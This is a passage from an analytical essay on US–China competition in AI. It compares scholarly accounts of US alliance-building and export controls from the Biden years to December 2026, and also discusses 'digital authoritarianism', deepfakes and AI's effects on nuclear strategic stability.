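Chang examines many of the same measures and calls them soft balancing. In this theory, a state uses mild methods when the rival's threat is still limited and the two countries share interests worth protecting. Chang finds both conditions in AI. China's army was keen on the technology, but the country had not overtaken the United States. It had 1,454 of the world's 5,896 AI companies, second to the United States with 2,257. The two countries also needed each other for trade, nuclear stability, counterterrorism and action on climate change. Besides imposing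 sanctions and coordinating with friendly governments, Washington funded research at home and used bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to spread AI principles that suited American values.

The two accounts differ on the purpose of the alliances. A soft balancer tries to restrain threatening conduct with few resources and does not set out to change the distribution of power. Yin and Liu think the United States wanted lasting superiority for a bloc it led, and they treat obstructing China's development as the purpose of the alliances. Some of Chang's own evidence fits their view better. The NSCAI's target of staying two generations ahead in chips concerns relative power, regardless of how China uses its chips.

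They also explain American restraint differently. Chang attributes it to interests the United States shares with China, while Yin and Liu stress the harm a wider blockade would do to America itself and the belief that a narrower one would work better. If Chang is right, Washington can be expected to hold back when a new control endangers cooperation on an issue such as nuclear risk, whereas if Yin and Liu are right, it can be expected to tighten controls as soon as enough allies join to make them effective.

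Soft balancing is hard to test because the theory assumes that states hide it inside ordinary diplomacy. Chang accepts inferring intention from effects, but critics such as Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander object that scholars may be relabelling everyday friction. In AI policy the intention was hardly hidden, since officials said openly that China was the problem. To show that great powers can balance each other softly, Chang cites research on US policy toward Japan between the world wars, though that rivalry led to war with the attack on Pearl Harbor. Chang acknowledges that worsening relations or faster Chinese progress could push Washington into an AI arms race, so soft balancing may be only a stage.

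### The dispute over "digital authoritarianism"

The American case for an alliance of democracies rested partly on the charge that China practices "digital authoritarianism", using digital technology to watch and control its own people and exporting the tools and methods to other governments. *The Dangers of the Global Spread of China's Digital Authoritarianism* (2023), testimony published by CNAS, called this "a profound threat to global freedoms" and urged democracies to resist it together. Biden had spoken of a contest between "techno-democracies" and "techno-autocracies". In Yin and Liu's view, such language turns a dispute about technology into one about ideology, which makes it easier to recruit allies.

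Qiu develops this objection, arguing that values rarely decide what a state does and mostly justify it afterwards. In Qiu's account, Washington gains a "moral power" by presenting Chinese products as immoral as well as risky, and can use it to exclude competitors and strengthen American companies. Qiu also accuses Washington of double standards, citing the PRISM mass surveillance programme, the 2018 CLOUD Act (which lets American authorities demand data that companies store abroad), and Washington's muted response when India restricted the internet in Kashmir for 550 days. The Chinese counter-charge is "digital hegemony" (数字霸权). Chen explains in *Digital Hegemony* that this charge presents American dominance of technology as a threat to other countries' digital rights, but the rights it refers to are those of states rather than individuals.

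Pointing out double standards shows that the accuser is inconsistent but does not answer the accusation. Qiu defends cameras and data collection as popular tools of city management and does not discuss Xinjiang. Yet according to Chang's list of sanctions, Xinjiang was the stated reason for some of the most important American measures against Chinese AI, including the October 2019 blacklisting of 28 organisations, among them the camera maker Hikvision and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. Chinese sources also support part of the export claim. Carrozza (2025), in *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road*, studied Chinese-language texts and found that official discourse presents the country's digital projects abroad as a way to promote its own model of governance, in contrast with Western ones.

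A country may want to spread its model without succeeding. In *デジタル技術が促進する新たな「たたかい」* ("The new 'struggle' that digital technology is driving"), a commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Osawa Suguru (2024) says it is still unclear how digital technology affects authoritarian rule or the international order. Qiu also does not prove that the label did the damage. Qiu counts India's ban on TikTok and WeChat among the label's effects, but India imposed that ban two weeks after a deadly clash with Chinese troops on the border.

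Liu wrote about the charge himself in 《“数字威权主义”论与数字时代的大国竞争》 ("The 'digital authoritarianism' thesis and great-power competition in the digital age"), published in the second 2022 issue of 美国研究, a Chinese journal of American studies. The title connects the charge with great-power competition, much as the alliance paper had done. Qiu cites the article only for the American complaint that China's rejection of an open internet shuts out foreign platforms. Liu was reporting that complaint, and the citation doesn't show how he judged it.

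The charge did lead to some joint policy. At Biden's democracy summit in December 2021, the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced that they would use export controls to restrict software and other technology that enables serious human rights abuses. This was close to the agenda Yin and Liu had thought suitable for a broad democratic coalition. But only four governments launched it, and Denmark and Norway were on neither the T-10 nor the T-12 list.

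## 2022 to December 2026: later US policy set against these expectations

In 2022 Liu also wrote about AI as a danger to China itself. His article 《深度伪造与国家安全：基于总体国家安全观的视角》 ("Deepfakes and national security from the perspective of the overall national security concept") deals with convincing fake images, sound and video made with AI. The "overall national security concept" is Xi Jinping's doctrine that security covers politics, the economy, culture and technology as well as defence.

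According to Lee (2024), in *Deepfakes with Chinese Characteristics*, the dangers the article covers include impersonating officials to commit fraud, manipulating the stock market and inventing emergencies. Zhang Rui and Xiao Yi (2025), in *深度伪造与国际政治的新图像时代* ("Deepfakes and the new age of images in international politics"), quote Liu's charge that Western media published many false reports, some using deepfakes, to smear Chinese policy in Xinjiang. They cite the same pages for a similar charge about Hong Kong. They identify no such video, so readers cannot check either charge.

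Yin and Liu had accused the Trump administration of "pan-securitisation". Xi's doctrine is also very broad, and Liu used it here as his framework. The two positions are compatible if deepfakes are a serious danger and American fears of Chinese technology are exaggerated, but each claim needs evidence. Zhang and Xiao's evidence on deepfakes is mixed. They write that fakes rarely misled decision-makers in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, partly because the real pictures were shocking enough. They worry more about the slow damage that fakes could do in peacetime. Lee is concerned about China's use of deepfakes and cites altered footage of Lai Ching-te, a candidate in Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, though Beijing's involvement is only suspected.

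Liu is not known to have revisited the 2021 forecasts, so the comparison that follows is not his. The forecasts concerned Biden, so Trump's second term, which began in January 2025, tests whether Biden's policy would last rather than whether the forecasts were right.

### Multilateral limits on China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences to sell advanced AI chips and the machines that make them to China, and it planned to refuse most applications. The rules also covered many chips that foreign companies make with American technology. Americans needed permission to help Chinese factories produce advanced chips.

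Yin and Liu had expected Biden to work with allies to limit China. On chips he did, although the allies joined a policy that Washington had already chosen. Japan and the Netherlands, the main foreign suppliers of chipmaking machines, agreed in January 2023 to restrictions similar to the American ones. The Japanese rules took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September. Without these rules, Chinese factories could have replaced many American machines with Japanese and Dutch ones. Washington also exempted the Chinese factories of the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, which gave Seoul a reason to tolerate the controls.

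The T-10 was never formed. Its closest equivalent was a framework for AI chip exports that Biden's officials issued in January 2025, days before he left office. It placed few limits on sales to a favoured group of 18 partners and capped sales to most other countries. The group included the other nine proposed T-10 members, the Netherlands and Taiwan, but not India or Israel. However, the group was only a list in an American regulation, and its members made no decisions together. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was scrapping the framework.

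The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, called for allies to copy US controls and not take over the sales that American companies gave up. If persuasion failed, it recommended tariffs and wider use of US rules on foreign-made goods. Trump also ordered an AI export programme, under which groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers, and federal agencies help with the financing. The programme fits Yin and Liu's expectation that Washington would reward partners with technology. It also gives countries outside the old T-10 and T-12 lists a way to take part, though only as customers.

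In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("The new stage of US–China AI rivalry in Trump's second term"), Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (2025) describe this as a preference for acting alone or with a few partners, in a system built around American industry. That seems right, though they are less convincing on the "Chip 4", a grouping of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They write that Washington used it to keep the most advanced chip-printing machines from China, but those machines come from the Netherlands, which is not a member.

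It is harder to say whether the controls did the serious damage to Chinese technology that Yin and Liu expected. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to the leading Western ones in mathematics and coding. Lu and Cai put the computing power it needed at a twentieth of the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4. The comparison is unfair, because GPT-4 was almost two years old and training had become cheaper everywhere. Still, R1 showed that the controls had not prevented China from developing advanced models. R1 alone cannot establish whether the controls did serious damage, because it is unknown how much faster Chinese companies would have progressed with unlimited chips.

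### Flexible measures beside hard ones

Biden's officials held talks with Beijing on AI while tightening the chip rules, and the forecast was loose enough for that to satisfy it. It is more useful to ask whether the measures served a single purpose, which became hard to tell in Trump's second term.

In April 2025 the administration blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, AI chips that the two American companies had designed to comply with earlier limits. By August it had agreed to let sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, for 25 per cent. The revenue share does not make the chips less useful to the Chinese army. Officials may have preferred to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips rather than leave the market to Huawei. Lu and Cai partly interpret the August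 arrangement this way, and add that it gave Washington money and a means of tracking the chips.

Lu and Cai also argue that under Trump the American aim moved from staying ahead to "locking in the gap" (锁死差距). The sales are hard to reconcile with that aim. The change Lu and Cai describe also began earlier, under Biden. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan said that a lead of a couple of generations, the kind of target the NSCAI had set eighteen months before, was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible.

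Other controls did become broader. Lu and Cai report that by 29 September 2025, the US list of foreign organisations that need special licences had 3,163 entries, many of them Chinese. On that day the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. They write that the "small yard, high fence" had become a "large yard with deep walls" (大院深墙). But Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, a month later, and Washington then suspended the ownership rule for a year. Its willingness to trade the rule away so quickly suggests that it did not see the rule as essential to US security.

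The National Security Strategy dated November 2025 supports the same conclusion. It called for American technology and standards to lead the world in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, but unlike the 2017 strategy, it was not organised around great-power competition. It gave priority to the Western Hemisphere and treated China largely as an economic competitor with which the United States should trade on fairer terms. Yin and Liu had based their account on a doctrine that both parties seemed to accept, but by the end of 2025 the White House was less committed to it than Congress was.

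Other Chinese scholars see more continuity. In *特朗普政府人工智能政策的国家安全逻辑* ("The national security logic of the Trump administration's AI policy"), Jin Canrong and Shen Xinyu (2025) think Trump replaced the largely "anti-science" attitude of his first term with "techno-accelerationism", the belief that government should speed up technology. They attribute this shift to great-power competition during an industrial revolution. The Action Plan's main title, *Winning the Race*, supports their explanation. The chip sales suggest that Trump was also willing to bargain over what the United States would need to win.

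### Science advisers, technology review and basic research

Biden signed the order re-establishing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on 27 January 2021 and named its members that September. The forecast was correct, but Biden had already signed the order when the paper appeared. He was also the first president to give his science adviser a seat in the cabinet, according to *拜登政府对华科技战略的梯次化特点* ("The tiered character of the Biden administration's technology strategy towards China").

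The expectation of stricter technology review also proved correct. In August 2023 Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI, and the rules took effect in January 2025. In October 2023 he signed an executive order that, among other things, made developers of the most powerful AI models report their safety tests to the government. The investment limits keep American money and know-how from a rival, but the reporting requirement addresses risks that an American company's own model might create. It would make sense even if China had no AI industry, which counts against the view that US technology governance simply serves rivalry.

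Trump kept the investment rules but revoked the safety order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that directed officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Lu and Cai point out that policy was more cautious in practice, since the White House budget office kept some risk management rules for federal agencies' use of AI.

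The return to basic research largely failed. The study of Biden's tiered strategy says he preferred strengthening the United States to weakening China, and cites a federal research budget of $210 billion for 2024, the largest ever, but that was the amount Biden requested. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, while its large increases for science were only authorisations, which Congress could later decline to fund. For 2024, the act authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine. Congress gave it about $9 billion, less than the year before. Trump then proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half for 2026, but Congress rejected most of the cut.

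The study's general claim about Biden also fits the early years of his presidency better than the later ones. After October 2022, measures to weaken China were at least as prominent as measures to strengthen the United States. The measures against China didn't need annual funding votes, which may be why they lasted better than the research budgets.

### Does AI weaken strategic stability?

Strategic stability depends on each nuclear power's ability to retaliate after an attack. AI could upset this if it helped one side find the other's missiles or rushed leaders into a decision based on wrong information. Chinese scholars disagree about how likely this is. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong argued in 2020 that AI leaves nuclear stability intact. In 2025 Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao argued that American military AI raises the risk of first strikes and of an arms race.

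Lu and Cai are also worried, and they explain how the danger might arise. Nuclear restraint depends on each side having a fair idea of what the other can do. Governments keep military AI secret, and outsiders cannot easily observe it because it is built into networks, software and data links. Planners then assume the worst, mistake a rival's defensive system for an offensive one, and build more of their own. In a crisis, fast AI systems leave less time for decisions and may tempt a government to skip steps that require human approval. They add that the United States and China had no basic rules on warning each other or establishing what caused an accident involving autonomous weapons, automated attacks or deepfakes.

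This reasoning is plausible, but it does not show that AI has already made a first strike more attractive. Greater uncertainty can also make a government more careful. A leader who is unsure whether AI has found all of an enemy's missiles has a strong reason not to attack, since a few surviving missiles would be enough for a devastating retaliation. The pessimists have a better case on arms racing, because governments often buy more weapons when they are uncertain about a rival, even when nobody plans to use them.

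Some of the disagreement is about what strategic stability means. In the narrow sense it concerns nuclear retaliation, but some Chinese scholars also include trade, political trust, exchanges between societies and the ability to manage crises. AI could damage several of these without changing the nuclear balance. Jia Zifang and Wang suggest as much in a later paper, *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* (2025) ("The effects of generative AI on international security"). They argue that AI that produces text and images raises the risk of conflict between states through cognitive warfare, meaning attempts to change what people in another country believe and how they decide. This is compatible with their 2020 position, since two countries can slide into a conflict that neither wants to make nuclear.

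Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) argue that treating AI as a second nuclear technology because both are disruptive hides how differently they work and how differently they affect security. They also argue that seeing US–China rivalry as a repeat of the Cold War leaves out every other country and organisation. They conclude that governments should not copy nuclear controls when they design institutions for AI. The UN secretary-general has repeatedly proposed an AI agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, but that model suits uranium plants better than software, which is easy to copy and hard to count.

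Some lessons from the nuclear age still apply despite this objection. Hotlines and advance notice of tests worked because they reduced misunderstanding, and governments can misunderstand each other about AI too.

Liu has no known view on first strikes. His deepfake article is closest to Jia Zifang and Wang's later one, since both are about the harm false information can do. Yin and Liu's 2021 papers are about rivalry over technology. In the paper on alliances, European governments have their own aims and may frustrate American plans, so it would be unfair to read it as the kind of Cold War thinking that Su and Jia Kai criticise, though the papers' subject makes that reading easy.

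### The 2026 agreement on an AI dialogue

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. Officials from the two countries had held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Sun Chenghao describes in a collection published in June 2026 by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that human beings should keep control over nuclear weapons. The NSCAI had asked for such a commitment in 2021.

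The Geneva meeting and the nuclear agreement show that securitisation does not always block cooperation. American controls on chips were already strict when the two sides met in Geneva, and Washington tightened them again about two weeks after the nuclear agreement. This fits the argument of *超越二元论* (2025) ("Beyond dualism"), which criticises placing relations between countries on a single line from competition to cooperation, because two governments can have a great deal of both.

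A weaker form of Yin and Liu's claim still holds. The commitment on nuclear weapons required little of either government, since neither had wanted to hand the decision to a machine, and it included no inspections. The two governments did not agree on chips, technical standards or shared safety tests, where one of them would have had to give something up. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua center's deputy director, similarly argues in the same collection that treating China purely as a strategic rival may help to unite American politicians but can leave less room for practical work on shared risks.

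The May 2026 agreement to hold a dialogue is so far weak evidence for either side. A month later, Xiao was still recommending better communication about serious AI incidents, joint discussion of safety testing and first steps towards trust in military AI. If the dialogue produced any of these, especially joint work on testing, that would be much stronger evidence than the agreement itself.

The timing can also be read in Yin and Liu's favour. By May 2026 Trump had permitted the sale of stronger chips, suspended the ownership rule and approved a strategy that treated China mainly as an economic competitor. Washington may have been more willing to talk because it had come to see somewhat less of the relationship as a security matter, as one would expect if their claim were right. The Geneva talks are harder to explain this way, because Biden's officials had made no comparable concessions.
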